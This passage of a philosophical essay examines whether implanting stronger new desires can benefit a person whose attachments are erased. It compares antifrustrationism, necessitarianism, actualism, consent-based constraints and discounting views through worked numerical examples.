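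The theory has an even worse problem from the woman's own standpoint. If somebody offers her the pill and she can refuse, the new desires depend on her choice, so she leaves them out and the pill is bad for her. If she cannot stop the doctor from giving it to her, the new desires don't depend on anything she does, so she has to count them and ought to regard the pill as good for her even before she takes it. The theory therefore supports her refusal only when she is free to refuse. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, since the agent and the subject can hold opposite views about what benefits the subject and both be correct. This is especially damaging to the theory as a reply to the replaceability objection, because the objection is based on the forced pill.

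A necessitarian could keep the standpoint fixed and say that the doctor's choice alone determines which desires count when anyone asks about the coffee. That would remove the disagreement with the nurse over whether the pill benefits the woman. But the new desires must count when the nurse later asks whether to give the woman a science book, so the woman's welfare would still vary with the decision being discussed.

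Even within a single choice, the rule excludes too much. A different pill might erase the woman's attachments and give her new desires with a strength of 150, all of them frustrated. If the new desires do not count, this pill scores −30, the same as the one that makes her life blissful. Her existing wish not to be miserable might make some difference, but a necessitarian can't count the new frustrations themselves. Painless death on the day of the choice would also score −30, because it would frustrate the same old desires and nothing afterwards would count. Yet many people who would refuse the blissful pill would still prefer it to dying.

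The same gap appears in ordinary decisions about children. A couple are choosing between two schools for their daughter, who would form different friendships and ambitions at each. Most of what she will care about as an adult depends on the choice, so the rule excludes it from consideration. Her parents can consider needs she will have at either school, such as health and company, but not that she would come to love music at one and feel thwarted at the other.

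### Which proposals survive

The table gives each proposal's result for the pill and for Dietz's two tests. The results for antifrustrationism hold if erased desires count as frustrated, and those for necessitarianism hold if her attachments count as lasting desires.

| Proposal | Without pill | With pill | Benefit once the desire exists | Benefit from the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifrustrationism | −10 | −65 | Yes | Yes |
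| Excluding wrongly caused desires | +80 | −30 | No | No |
| Presentism, before the pill | +80 | −30 | Yes | No |
| Idealised desires, present self only | +80 | −30 | Yes | No |
| Idealised desires, later selves too | +80 | +120 | Yes | Yes |
| Necessitarianism or choice-relative view, for the person giving the pill | +80 | −30 | Yes | Yes |
| Choice-relative view, for a powerless bystander | +80 | +120 | Yes | Yes |

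Only antifrustrationism and necessitarianism, including its choice-relative form, block the pill and also pass the tests, but each has a different drawback. An antifrustrationist can explain why a pill that causes misery is worse than one that causes bliss, but must accept that a happy life is no better than none. A necessitarian can say that the woman's present life is good for her, but cannot count the misery against a pill that causes it.

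Dietz concludes that every attempt to build the reactive idea into a theory of welfare has significant drawbacks, and rejects Dorsey's alternative of moving it into a theory of reasons. The comparison of A, B and C suggests that such drawbacks are unavoidable, because anyone who wants creating a desire to be neutral and satisfying it to be beneficial must give up something we normally assume about welfare. But this does not by itself favour the proactive view, which still faces the original objection. Somebody who is certain that the woman is worse off with the pill may reasonably prefer an odd theory to one that implies the doctor should go ahead.

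St. Jules, who builds on Barry and Dietz, adopts neither presentism nor necessitarianism about people, and thinks we should also care about those whose existence depends on what we do, though not by trying to create more of them. A parallel view about desires could count the misery without counting the bliss. St. Jules also considers a hybrid that recognises both kinds of reason, so that new desires count but must be stronger to justify replacement. Averaging the necessitarian and summative scores with equal weight gives the woman 80 without the pill and 45 with it. The hybrid favours replacement only once the new desires exceed a strength of 220, twice what a summative theory requires. St. Jules rejects it because it still imposes too much on her.

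Zinke is sceptical about any such priority for existing desires. Zinke finds it appealing to say that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible, for instance because they conflict, but argues that a pure preference utilitarian cannot justify this rule. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, it makes no difference whether we obtain it by changing the world or the person, and the obvious reasons for the rule, such as autonomy, come from outside preference utilitarianism. This is a good argument against someone who cares only about the amount, but it does not answer Barry, who denied that the amount is what matters, or Chappell, who prefers his present goals because they are what he cares about.

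Dietz suggests that recent work on population ethics may offer a better rule, in its accounts of why we should avoid creating miserable people but need not create happy ones. One account is Johann Frick's. According to a passage of his quoted in *against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, we can have a reason for a person's sake against bringing about an outcome only if that person exists in it. A happy person who never exists therefore gives us no reason against a world without her, but a miserable person gives us a reason against the world that contains her. If the same holds for desires, the new passion is no reason against leaving the woman alone, because it does not exist in that outcome. Her old attachments do exist in the outcome with the pill, at least until she takes it, so their frustration is a reason against giving it to her. Implanted misery would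 also count as a reason against implanting it. But on this rule alone, nobody has a reason to introduce a friend to sailing for the sake of the pleasure he would come to take in it, since his love of sailing would not exist if he were never introduced to it.

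## Can each outcome be judged by the desires people would have in it?

Actualists start from an idea similar to Frick's, but they also let desires count in favour of the outcome in which people have them. On their view, the desires that matter are those people actually have at some time. If the woman never gets the pill, her passion for science never exists and nobody has any reason to satisfy it, but if she does get it, the passion counts in full, just as her love for her family does. Actualists can therefore include future desires, which presentists ignore, and desires that the choice itself creates, which necessitarians ignore. Heathwood uses "actualist" differently, for a theory of welfare that relies on the desires people have and not on those they would have if they were better informed.

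### Strong and weak actualism

Because the choice affects which desires are actual, an actualist cannot list the relevant desires in advance. Instead, one tests each option separately:

1. Suppose that somebody chooses the option.
2. List the desires that people then have at any time, including those that the option goes on to erase.
3. Use these same desires to score every option, including the ones that nobody chose.
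4. See whether any other option scores higher than the supposed one. If none does, the option passes its own test.

In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) distinguished two ways of reaching a verdict from here, although he was writing about people whose existence depends on a choice, not about desires. Strong actualists run the test only for the actual outcome, and judge every option by the desires in it. Weak actualists judge each option by the desires in its own outcome, so an option is permissible if and only if it passes its own test. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) find the name "weak actualism" misleading, because the verdicts do not depend on which outcome is actual, and call the view Conditional Maximization instead.

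The difference matters when choosing an option would create a desire against it. Suppose a drug would make a patient find the sound of rain unbearable, and set aside her general wish not to suffer. Strong actualism implies that giving her the drug is wrong if the doctor gives it, because she then hates the sound, but permissible if he doesn't, because the aversion never exists. A doctor who refrains therefore has a permission that he would lose by using it. Spencer argues in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* that there are no such permissions, because whatever makes an act permissible must still be true if one performs it.

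Weak actualism avoids this problem. Giving the drug fails when judged by the desires people would have if it were given, so it is wrong whether or not the doctor gives it. This gives weak actualism an advantage over necessitarianism, which could not count the misery a pill implants as a reason against giving the pill.

Weak actualism still doesn't count some frustrated desires against the choice that creates them. Suppose the drug makes the patient long to walk on Mars, which she will not do in either outcome. Her longing is frustrated whatever the doctor chooses, so on this view it gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. St. Jules accepts this, and objects to theories that treat a frustrated desire as bad for someone who does not mind having it. Most people would mind, and their dislike of the longing would then count against the drug.

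### Alice and Bobby

St. Jules defends a version of actualism that is also an object view, so what matters is the things people care about, not how many satisfied desires they have. The main example has two outcomes. In Adopt, the parents of a boy called Bobby die, and Alice meets and adopts him. She is an excellent mother and comes to care deeply about his welfare. His life is very good overall, but losing his parents has left him with some trauma, and he would have been better off if they had lived. In Survive, they do live, and Alice never adopts him.

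St. Jules sets aside the interests of Bobby and his parents and asks which outcome is better, judged only by Alice's concern for Bobby. This concern exists only in Adopt. It includes a favourable attitude to his life there, but because Alice cares about him, she would prefer that his parents had lived.

St. Jules gives two arguments for Survive. The first considers where our deliberation leads. If we are heading for Adopt, Alice will come to care about Bobby, which gives us a reason to switch to Survive. If we are heading for Survive, she will never have this concern, so it gives us no reason to switch to Adopt. We therefore end up at Survive wherever we start. The second argument applies the weak actualist's test. Adopt fails because it is not the best outcome according to the desire Alice has in it. Survive passes because Alice has no such desire in it, so nothing on her behalf counts against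 it.

Other theories handle the case differently:

- Summative theorists may say that Adopt is better on Alice's behalf, since it contains an important and mostly satisfied attachment that Survive lacks.
- Presentists leave out her concern because it does not exist yet, so on its behalf they are indifferent.
- Necessitarians are also indifferent, because her concern will exist in only one of the outcomes.
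- Antifrustrationists prefer Survive, because in Adopt her wish for Bobby's welfare is partly frustrated.

St. Jules objects to the indifference of presentists and necessitarians because Alice herself would not be indifferent. After adopting Bobby, she could complain that the people who let his parents die had ignored what she cares about. If they had saved his parents, she would have had no complaint.

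Antifrustrationists agree with St. Jules about the verdict, but their reason has a strange consequence. If Bobby had died with his parents, Alice would never have come to care about him, so she would have had no concern for him that could be frustrated. Considering only that concern, an antifrustrationist must say that his death would have been better than the adoption, which no mother who loved her son would accept. An actualist who compares only these two outcomes can say that the adoption passes when judged by the desires people have in it, because Alice is glad that Bobby is alive.

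The example depends on what Alice's love is like. St. Jules assumes that it is much more selfless than selfish, and would suspect that a mother who did not prefer Survive cared partly about what she had gained. But most attachments include a wish to be with the other person. If this wish were strong enough, Alice would prefer Adopt in Adopt, and both outcomes would pass. Her love would still be real, and the case would be closer to that of the pill.

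### Two permissible outcomes

Alice's love for Bobby counts against the event that produced it, but the woman's love of science counts in favour of the pill. In the numerical example, her old desires contribute +80 without the pill and −30 with it, and her new desires have a strength of 150. If she gets the pill, she actually has the new desires, so an actualist must also use them to judge the life she would have had without it. That life would have frustrated them all, so its score falls from +80 to −70.

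| Desires used to judge | Withholding the pill | Giving the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has if nobody gives it to her | +80 | −30 |
| Those she has if somebody gives it to her | −70 | +120 |

In the first row, withholding the pill is better by 110. In the second row, her old desires still favour withholding it by 110, but her new ones favour giving it by 300, because they go from complete frustration to complete satisfaction, so giving it is better by 190. Each option is better according to the desires she would have if it were chosen, so weak actualism permits both.

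The new desires don't even need to be that strong. On a summative theory, the pill is better for the woman only if the new desires have a strength above 110. Weak actualism permits the pill once they reach 55, because satisfying a desire of that strength instead of frustrating it makes a difference of 110. At a strength of 60, a summative theorist would leave her alone, but a weak actualist would allow the doctor to give her the pill.

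According to *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a principled objection to the pill must both count the frustration of the original attitudes as bad and prevent the new attitudes from entirely outweighing this loss. Weak actualism meets the first condition but not the second. In the outcome with the pill, the woman's old love is one desire among others, and the new passion outweighs it.

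Strong actualism has a more disturbing implication. If the doctor gives her the pill, the second row applies, so he was obliged to give it. If he withholds it, the first row applies, so he was obliged to withhold it.

Spencer's own proposal, stable actualism, gives the same verdicts on the pill. It says that if any options are best both by the desires people actually have and by those they would have if somebody chose that option, only those options are permissible. Once the doctor has given the pill, giving it is the only option that meets both conditions. Spencer is willing to accept such verdicts about a person's own choices. In one of his examples, a woman will come to prefer cities if she moves to Glad City, but will be indifferent between the two places if she moves to Town. If prudence depends on actual preferences, moving to Glad City is permissible whatever she does, and moving to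 Town is permissible only if she moves there.

This is easier to accept about a change of address than about a pill someone is forced to take. Spencer also holds that deliberation can only eliminate options that would be wrong if chosen, and that choosing among the rest takes an act of will. The doctor's deliberation eliminates no options, so he may simply pick the pill.

Weak actualists can point out that the doctor may also leave the woman alone, even though her summative score would then be lower. They do not have to say that the pill is better for her, so they can accept step 5 of the objection. But they do not support St. Jules's stronger claim that the pill is worse for her. Like the view that the two lives are incomparable, weak actualism gives nobody a reason, for the woman's sake, to keep the pill from her.

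In an exchange about a man whose death makes room for somebody who gains more than he loses, St. Jules conceded that not all preference-affecting views count against this kind of replacement, because each outcome can be best for the people in it. St. Jules still considers views close to actualism the most promising, because they take up the attitudes people would really have, but thinks they need a better rule for choosing.

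### The reluctant spouse

Sometimes both options fail when each is judged by the desires people would have in it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines that you are considering marriage and know that you would prefer to be single if you married, and to be married if you stayed single. Under strong actualism, only the option you do not choose is permissible. Hare finds it odd that you can know in advance that you ought not to do whatever you are going to do. Weak actualists avoid this, but they have to say that both options are wrong, which doesn't help someone who must choose one of them.

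St. Jules proposes comparing the strengths of the two preferences, assuming that neither is better informed or more rational. Suppose that if you married, you would prefer being unmarried by 5, and if you stayed unmarried, you would prefer being married by 8. You should then marry, because you would mind that less. Spencer considers a similar rule as one way to complete stable actualism. He defines an option's regret as the highest available score minus the option's own score, both judged by the desires that exist if somebody chooses that option. Under this rule, when no option is stable in his sense, one should choose the option with the least regret.

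This is a sensible solution if we can compare the strength of preferences formed in such different lives. But it doesn't settle the pill case, because neither outcome involves any regret in this sense. If we extended the idea and chose the outcome with the larger margin in its favour, we would choose the pill, by 190 to 110. An actualist can reply that we compare strengths only to minimise complaints, and that neither outcome here leaves a complaint on balance. The doctor would then still be free to choose either.

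Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) also argues from the marriage case that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. A married person should not be troubled by the thought that she would have envied herself if she had stayed single. But applied to the pill, this principle removes the main reason for refusing it. Without the pill, the woman hates the thought of a life spent reading science, but she never leads that life. If we judge each life only by the desires she has while leading it and add them up, we are again comparing +120 with +80.

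### Lives that might have been

The −70 in the table is the score of the woman's happy life with her family, judged by desires she does not have in that life. This raises a different difficulty, because −70 is plainly wrong as a measure of how well that life would have gone for her.

Dietz makes this objection to actualism as a theory of welfare. Suppose that the hypnotist who makes a woman want *The Song of Roland* also buys her a copy. Since she actually wants the book, buying it benefits her, but according to actualism, hypnotising her does not. If he had bought the book without hypnotising her, that outcome would have satisfied her actual desire just as well. This explains why creating the desire adds nothing, but it also implies that, without the hypnosis, she would have benefited from a book she did not want and would never have read.

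Dietz reports a more dramatic version from Eden Lin. Actualism can imply that somebody would have been well off in a life that frustrated every desire she had in it. Suppose the woman takes the pill and comes to love science. In another possible life, she never took it, lost her family, and worked miserably in a laboratory, learning a great deal that she did not care to know. Judged by her actual desires, that life would have been good for her, because she would have learned so much.

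Weak actualists can reply that they use these scores only to test an option against its alternatives. The −70 measures how badly the life with her family would have served the desires she has after the pill, not how well off she would have been. This seems right, and it fits St. Jules's practice of asking what is better on behalf of a particular preference. But the replaceability objection is about whether the pill is better for the woman. If the scores do not measure her welfare, a weak actualist still needs an account of welfare to answer this question, or must explain why we can do without one.

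Dietz also doubts that actualism respects the idea behind Barry's slogan. Before acting, the hypnotist knows that the woman will benefit if he creates and satisfies the desire, and that she will not if he does nothing. Anyone who thinks we should respond to the desires people already have will find this unsatisfactory, even if the hypnosis itself has no value.

### Three or more options

With only two options, weak actualism never requires anyone to give the woman the original pill, but a third option can change this. Campbell and Kaczmarek use a choice about having a child to show the problem. Wilma can remain childless, with a welfare of 10. She can have a daughter, Pebbles, whose company would raise Wilma's welfare to 12, but Pebbles would have an inherited disease that made her miserable, at −1. Or Wilma can first have a treatment that would leave her at 2 but give Pebbles a happy life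 at 10.

If Wilma remains childless, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off with the miserable child, so remaining childless fails the test. Having the miserable child also fails, because the total for mother and daughter is 11, compared with 12 after the treatment. Only the treatment passes, so Wilma must have a child and sacrifice much of her own welfare. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap, and show that strong actualism and both of Spencer's completed versions of stable actualism lead to the same result.

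The same trap can make replacement obligatory. Suppose that the doctor has, besides the pill, a drug that would sharpen the woman's mind. She would keep her family and do better at her work, so the contribution of her old desires would rise from 80 to 90. But the drug would also give her the passion for science, with its strength of 150, and she would have no time to pursue it. By the desires she has in each outcome, the scores are:

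| Desires used to judge | Leaving her alone | Giving the drug | Giving the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has if left alone | +80 | +90 | −30 |
| Those she has with the drug | −70 | −60 | +120 |
| Those she has with the pill | −70 | −60 | +120 |

Leaving her alone fails because the drug would serve her existing desires slightly better. Giving her the drug fails because the pill would serve her resulting desires much better. Only the pill passes, so weak actualism now requires the doctor to give it. On this view, the drug's existence makes it wrong to leave her alone, even though giving her the drug is also wrong.

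Campbell and Kaczmarek consider a repair they call No Regrets Actualism. When no option is stable in Spencer's sense, an option that fails its own test may still be permissible if the alternative that beats it fails too. The doctor who leaves the woman alone would then do nothing wrong, because the drug that beats leaving her alone is itself beaten by the pill. But the repair is too permissive in other cases. If Wilma can only remain childless or gain slightly by having a child whose life is hellish, each option beats the other, so the repair permits her to have the child.

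A third option also undermines the comparison with antifrustrationism. Suppose that we can save Bobby's parents, let Alice adopt him, or let him die with them, and consider only Alice's concern for him. If Alice adopted Bobby, she would prefer that his parents had lived, so adoption fails when judged by the desires she would have in that outcome. Letting him die passes, because she would then never come to care about him. Weak actualists would therefore forbid the adoption and permit the death, which is close to the verdict that made antifrustrationism look perverse. Bobby's own desires would rule out letting him die, but an antifrustrationist can say that too.

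St. Jules recognises that most existing actualist views can lead to replacement when there are more than two options, and proposes to generalise a method that the economist Partha Dasgupta developed for population ethics. The generalised method starts with any rule for choosing between two options and derives a rule for choosing among more. This might prevent an option like the sharpening drug from making the pill obligatory. But the original case has only two options, and weak actualism permits both. The method can forbid the pill in that case only if the two-option rule already forbids it, and such a rule would have to give the woman's own attachments priority over implanted ones, which weak actualism does not do.

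## Could the change be wrong even if it made the person better off?

Even if the summative theorist is right that the woman's life would go better with the pill, the doctor might act wrongly by giving it to her, and she might have good reason to refuse it. Someone who finds no satisfactory theory of welfare that rules out the pill can therefore object to it for reasons other than her welfare. Those reasons should account for everything that seemed wrong with the pill.

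### What she owes to herself

Dorsey looks for such a reason in prudence. As Dietz explains, Dorsey distinguishes judgments about which particular things are good for a person, such as going into space if she longs to, from judgments about how well off she is overall, which give her welfare score. Dorsey says that prudence tells us to promote the particular goods, leaving out any that the choice itself would create, rather than to raise the score, as one might naturally assume. He also accepts an object view, on which these goods are the things a person desires. Together, these claims imply that a person has a prudential reason to do something if and only if it would promote something that she desires whether or not she does it.

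Under the rule, Faith, the pilot, has a reason to take the last set of tests, because she wants to be an astronaut whether or not she takes them. She would want to remain a pilot only if she took the pill, so that desire gives her no reason to take it. Dorsey describes becoming an astronaut as something Faith owes to herself, although her score would be the same either way.

Dorsey adapted a case from Arneson's in which the pill can even raise the score. An athlete dreams of Olympic-level success but will have mixed results if he pursues it. A pill would make him want to be a competent shuffleboard player instead, which he would easily manage. Dorsey says it would be a "terrible tragedy" for him to be content with that. The pill seems just as poor a substitute whether or not it would raise his score, so Dorsey concludes that the score does not determine what is prudent.

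The rule counts only the woman's old desires, so she has a strong reason to refuse the pill and none to accept it. Dietz grants that the rule avoids one problem with making welfare depend on who is judging it, because reasons always belong to a particular agent at a particular time. He also thinks the rule extends naturally to what we do for others. A nurse who could knock over the doctor's coffee cup would then have a reason to do so, because the new desires also depend on what the nurse does.

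Dietz objects that Dorsey needs to show both that the athlete has a prudential reason not to take the pill and that the pill would make him better off. The shuffleboard case supports the first claim. But it would show that the two can be true together only if the athlete also seemed better off with the pill, and if anything he seems worse off. Anyone who calls the change a terrible tragedy for him surely thinks that it makes him worse off. The case is therefore evidence for a different theory of welfare. If every such theory has problems that are too serious, Dietz thinks we should accept both that the pill is better for the athlete and that he has prudential reason to take it. *The Desire Machine* raises a similar difficulty by asking what, especially for a subjectivist, could make a choice prudent other than its effect on the person's welfare.

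Dorsey could answer that an event can be a tragedy for someone even if it leaves him better off. A refugee may lose his country, his language and most of his friends, and still have a better life thirty years later than he would have had at home. So Dietz is too quick to infer that a tragedy leaves someone worse off. But if we had known in advance how the refugee's life would go, most of us would have advised him to leave for his own good, while understanding why he grieved. The example therefore doesn't support Dorsey, who needs a case in which someone would be better off leaving but would be imprudent to leave.

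A bolder answer is to give up welfare scores altogether and speak only of what a person has prudential reason to do. Dietz points out that Dorsey explains prudential reasons as reasons concerned with a person's welfare, and welfare goods as things that directly benefit her. Both ideas are hard to understand without the idea of being better or worse off. We would also lose many ordinary judgments, such as that a hip operation left a patient better off. Dorsey could keep that judgment by giving up only comparisons in which a person's desires change. But then he would hold that the athlete's two lives are incomparable, so he could no longer say that the pill makes the athlete better off, and his theory would no longer separate prudence from welfare.

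His best answer is probably to take "what one owes to oneself" literally, as a reason that isn't about welfare. Dietz says that a person choosing between her existing desires and new ones might have reason to be true to herself, which favours keeping the desires she has. This would explain why the woman's refusal is sensible and not merely stubborn. But Dietz adds that this reason competes with her reason to be better off, and that a large enough gain will outweigh it. Suppose being true to herself counts for as much as 60 points of welfare. She should then refuse the original pill, which gains her only 40, but accept one whose new desires have a strength above 170.

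Dorsey's rule also shares a defect with necessitarianism. A different pill might give someone desires that would go unsatisfied, and under either view that frustration cannot count as a reason to refuse the pill.

### Consent and manipulation

Dorsey's theory condemns the pill even when the woman takes it freely. Many readers will think the real wrong is what the doctor does to her. They can appeal to a deontological constraint, a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when it would have better results. Such a constraint might forbid altering another person's attitudes without her consent. The doctor plainly breaks it, because he changes the attitudes the woman would have used to consider reasons for loving science more than her family, instead of giving her such reasons, which she could reject.

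In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules asks what this constraint is for. If the pill really would be better for the woman, a doctor who holds back is not doing so for her benefit. To St. Jules, a constraint with no basis in anyone's welfare or attitudes seems to impose a value on her when we should be listening to her. St. Jules also objects that a rule about one's own conduct gives nobody a reason to stop somebody else. The woman would not particularly care whether you drug her or let another person do it. If you must refrain but need not intervene, the rule seems to be partly about you. St. Jules grants that one can add a reason to stop others, but thinks this still doesn't explain what the constraint is for.

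The ethics of paternalism suggests that the change could be wrong even if it benefited the person. Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good without her agreement. Suppose a well-informed patient refuses an operation because she cannot bear the thought of surgery. The surgeon rightly believes that she would be better off with it, and operates while she is asleep. Most people would say that he has both benefited and wronged her. She had the authority to decide what happened to her body, and that authority would be worth little if she lost it whenever she decided badly.

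The constraint therefore protects something that belongs to the patient, although it does not promote her welfare. She can waive it by agreeing to the operation, which would make little sense if its purpose were to keep the surgeon's conscience clear. Other claims work the same way. A man who has borrowed fifty pounds from a friend still owes him the money, even if the friend will spend it on drink and be worse off.

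If the claim belongs to the woman, other people can have reason to defend it. A nurse who sees the doctor drop the pill into the coffee may pour the coffee away, just as she would stop a thief from taking the woman's purse. Her reason to intervene concerns the woman, though her duty may be weaker than the doctor's. She need not risk her life, for instance, and she may not drug one patient to stop the doctor from drugging two.

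The pill is in one way a worse wrong than the forced operation, because it removes the attitudes that would have led the woman to complain. The surgeon's patient can still complain and refuse to forgive him. The woman may be grateful to the doctor, but he produced her gratitude along with her other new attitudes. If this kind of approval could replace consent, anyone able to produce it could do whatever he liked to people, including enslave them, as long as he also made them content to be slaves. Someone can count the woman's later contentment as part of her welfare and still deny that it justifies what the doctor did.

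Voorhoeve helps explain why it matters who shapes a person's attitudes. He imagines a man who is completely indifferent to his own values and aims. The man may change his surroundings to get what he wants, but he never acts to shape himself, so any unity of purpose in his life is unintended. Committed people do try to shape themselves. A loving partner wants to go on loving and takes steps to keep the love alive when it weakens. An artist tries to develop her appreciation of art as well as to sell pictures. The doctor who gives the woman the pill undoes years of such effort and decides for her what will replace it. Voorhoeve counts the interest in shaping oneself as part of welfare, but a defender of the constraint can say that this interest also gives her a right to decide.

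I think this is a sound reply to the charge that the constraint has no point, but it doesn't answer all of St. Jules's case. Suppose there is no doctor, and a gas with the same effects as the pill leaks from a warehouse and drifts towards the room where the woman is sleeping. A nurse could easily and safely shut the window. Nobody is manipulating the woman, so there is no wrongdoer to stop. If the gas will make her better off, the nurse has a reason, for the woman's sake, to leave the window open.

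The nurse knows the woman has refused the pill, and she may think she should carry out a sleeping patient's decisions. That would justify shutting the window. But she would then be shutting it reluctantly, as if following a harmful instruction, and few people would see it that way. They would hurry across the room because they thought the woman was in danger.

A constraint against force and manipulation also doesn't forbid honest persuasion. Suppose the woman is free to choose and asks her oldest friend whether the pill would be good for her. If the friend accepts the summative score, she should say yes, and she has some reason to persuade the woman to take it. If the woman still refuses, the friend must regard her as sacrificing her own good for her attachments. Some people will accept that description, but the woman herself need not think she is giving up anything that would be good for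 her.

Finally, a defender must decide how firm the constraint is. Dietz holds that large enough gains in welfare outweigh respect for autonomy, just as they outweigh being true to oneself. On that view, the doctor could permissibly use his pill if it increased welfare enough. An absolute constraint would rule this out, but if someone could not be persuaded to agree, it would also forbid a tiny, harmless change to her tastes that would spare her decades of agony.

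### Trust, error and firm rules

Utilitarians can defend a rule requiring consent without treating it as a basic moral principle, by arguing that breaking it usually does more harm than good. St. Jules mentions several reasons for this and thinks they are probably good ones in practice. Without a person's consent, we should not be confident that we know what would benefit her. Even if we were right in one case, acting without her consent could weaken a habit of deference that prevents mistakes in others. Violating consent also damages trust and cooperation, while protecting it can win allies.

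The numerical example shows how much the risk of error can matter. If the pill works, the woman's total is +120. Suppose that when it fails, it erases her attachments but gives her no new ones, leaving her at −30. Leaving her alone gives +80. If p is the probability that the pill works, giving it to her has the higher expected total only if

−30 + 150p > 80

so p must be greater than about 0.73. If a failed pill instead gives her new desires that are all frustrated, her total falls to −180 and the doctor must be about 87 per cent sure. Real doctors would rarely have grounds for such confidence about a person's deepest attachments over the next forty years.

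A known policy of secret treatment would also harm many people who never received the pill. Patients would stop accepting coffee from their doctors and might stop consulting them. Families would wonder whether a sudden change of heart was genuine. A firm rule against secret treatment prevents this better than allowing it whenever someone feels sure it would help. A husband who wants to be rid of his wife, or an employer who wants more devoted workers, may easily persuade himself that the pill would make them happier.

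Utilitarians have debated a more extreme case, in which someone could kill people and replace them with happier ones. In a 2019 forum discussion, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, Carl Shulman argued that even extreme utilitarians have reason to reduce the conflict such ideas create with other people. If they cannot bind themselves psychologically, they can visibly refrain from seeking unaccountable power, or transfer power to people with less radical views. Another participant asked whether it would be best for every agent to do this. A ruthless dictator who already has the power to replace everyone may gain little by making such a commitment.

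The same problem arises with the pill, where indirect reasons fail in some of the most frightening cases. These reasons are strong for a doctor who is unsure of the effects and needs her patients' trust, but weak for someone who has a perfect pill and can keep it secret. A ruler who could give the pill to everyone would not even need secrecy, because he could make trust in him one of the new attitudes.

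These indirect reasons also explain the wrong in a strange way. If the only objection to drugging the woman is that it might undermine trust, a doctor who is certain of success and secrecy has nothing to regret on her account. In the case of the drifting gas, nobody breaks a promise or betrays a patient, so the nurse's only indirect reason to shut the window is that the effects might be worse than she has heard.

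A utilitarian can reply that we should not expect our intuitions to follow these stipulations. People who grow up with a useful rule against manipulation learn to feel that breaking it is wrong in itself, and they still feel this when told to assume that the pill is perfect. On this view, the strength of our reaction reflects how useful the rule is and is little evidence about welfare. That may well explain part of our anger at the doctor. It explains the woman's own reluctance less convincingly, because she may be thinking only about her daughter, and she is afraid that the pill will work.

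### Giving new desires less weight

Perhaps the doctor goes wrong because he gives too much weight to what the pill would create. In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, Chappell (2022) recommends a similar view about people, on which we have a weak, impersonal reason to create a happy life, but when someone already exists we also have a reason to help her for her own sake. Saving a life therefore matters more than creating one, but creating one still matters. The hybrid that St. Jules considers for attitudes is similar, and we can generalise it by giving newly created satisfaction some fraction k of the weight of existing desires.

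The woman's pill is then better for her only if 150k is greater than 110, so k must exceed about 0.73. Any steeper discount blocks this particular pill. But for every discount short of complete exclusion, a stronger pill will succeed:

| Weight of new satisfaction (k) | Strength the new desires must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 |
| 0.73 | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 440 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 |
| 0 | No strength is enough |

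Chappell accepts a corresponding feature of his own proposal, that a vast number of weak reasons to create happy lives can add up to an overwhelmingly strong one. If the same is true of desires, a manipulator can create enough small new satisfactions to outweigh a marriage.

A discount answers the objection if the complaint about the pill was only that a summative theorist would exchange a family for a slightly better score. With the discount, the woman would keep her attachments unless the alternative were very much better, which is how many sensible people treat a large change in their lives. Some will think it unreasonable to resist change more strongly than this. They may also doubt whether anyone can imagine a desire ten times as strong as love for a child, and therefore whether we can trust our resistance to very powerful pills.

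But the objection, as St. Jules presents it, is not that the gain is too small. If the woman rejects the pill because satisfaction she doesn't want cannot make up for losing people she loves, offering her more of it does not answer her, just as a mother who refuses a thousand pounds for her daughter would also refuse two thousand. For someone who agrees with the woman, the problem remains, because the hybrid requires a larger gain to justify replacing her attachments but still allows a large enough gain to justify it.

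It is also hard to decide whether the discount should cover new frustrations as well as new satisfactions. If it covers both, implanted misery counts for less than ordinary misery, which seems wrong. If it covers only satisfactions, many ordinary interests count as making people worse off. Suppose a man takes up sailing, and over the years his love of it brings him satisfactions worth 10 and frustrations worth 8. With a weight of 0.5 for the satisfactions, the balance is 5 − 8 = −3. On this view, he would be better off not taking up sailing unless it also serves desires he already has, such as a wish for company or adventure.

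### Loss of continuity

On another mixed view, the pill's drawback is that so little of the woman survives it. She may be the same human being as the person who later lives with the science books, but she is only partly connected to that person psychologically. If a later benefit matters less to someone the less she is connected to the person who receives it, the pill's benefits should count for less.

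One can express this by multiplying everything that happens after the pill by a degree of continuity c, from 0 to 1. The 35 from desires satisfied before the pill keeps its full weight, while the 150 from her new desires and the −65 from her frustrated old ones shrink with c, so her total is

35 + 85c

Without the pill, if we ignore gradual change in her character, it is still 80. The pill is better for her only if c is above about 0.53.

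This depends on what counts as continuity. In a comment on the article, St. Jules describes the preservation of identity as vague and a matter of degree, depending on how many memories and other dispositions a person inherits from their past self. The pill could leave most of these unchanged. Arneson would still remember his wedding and know how to argue about utilitarianism, and he might keep his sense of humour. If the attachments make up only a third of what connects him with his past, c is about 0.67 and replacing them still benefits him. A gradual pill, like the one in Heathwood's Brand-New Life, would preserve even more continuity if we measured it from one day to the next.

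Manipulation from outside often disrupts continuity more than change from within, because a person who takes up the piano or works on her temper usually builds on what she already cares about. But St. Jules has a better explanation than continuity for why such changes are acceptable, which is that people who change themselves through practice usually want to change. The doctor may want the woman to change, but his preference doesn't make the change good for her. Continuity cannot explain the difference between a pill she takes gladly and one she is forced to take, because both could leave her with exactly the same memories and dispositions.

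Discounting for continuity gives even worse results when the pill causes misery. If all the new desires are frustrated, the woman's total is 35 − 215c, which is about −159 when c is 0.9 but +13.5 when c is 0.1. By this measure, the more thoroughly the doctor destroys her personality before making her miserable, the less he harms her. Yet someone who expects to be in agony tomorrow would hardly be reassured to hear that she will first lose her memories and affections. A theorist could avoid this result by counting lost continuity as a separate harm and leaving later benefits and other harms undiscounted. The original pill would then be worse for her if the separate harm were above 40, but the benefits of a stronger pill would again outweigh it.

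### Lives on different scales

All these calculations assume that satisfaction from the new desires and satisfaction from the old ones are amounts of the same thing. If they are not, the pill cannot raise the woman's total, so there is no gain that an objection to the change would have to outweigh.

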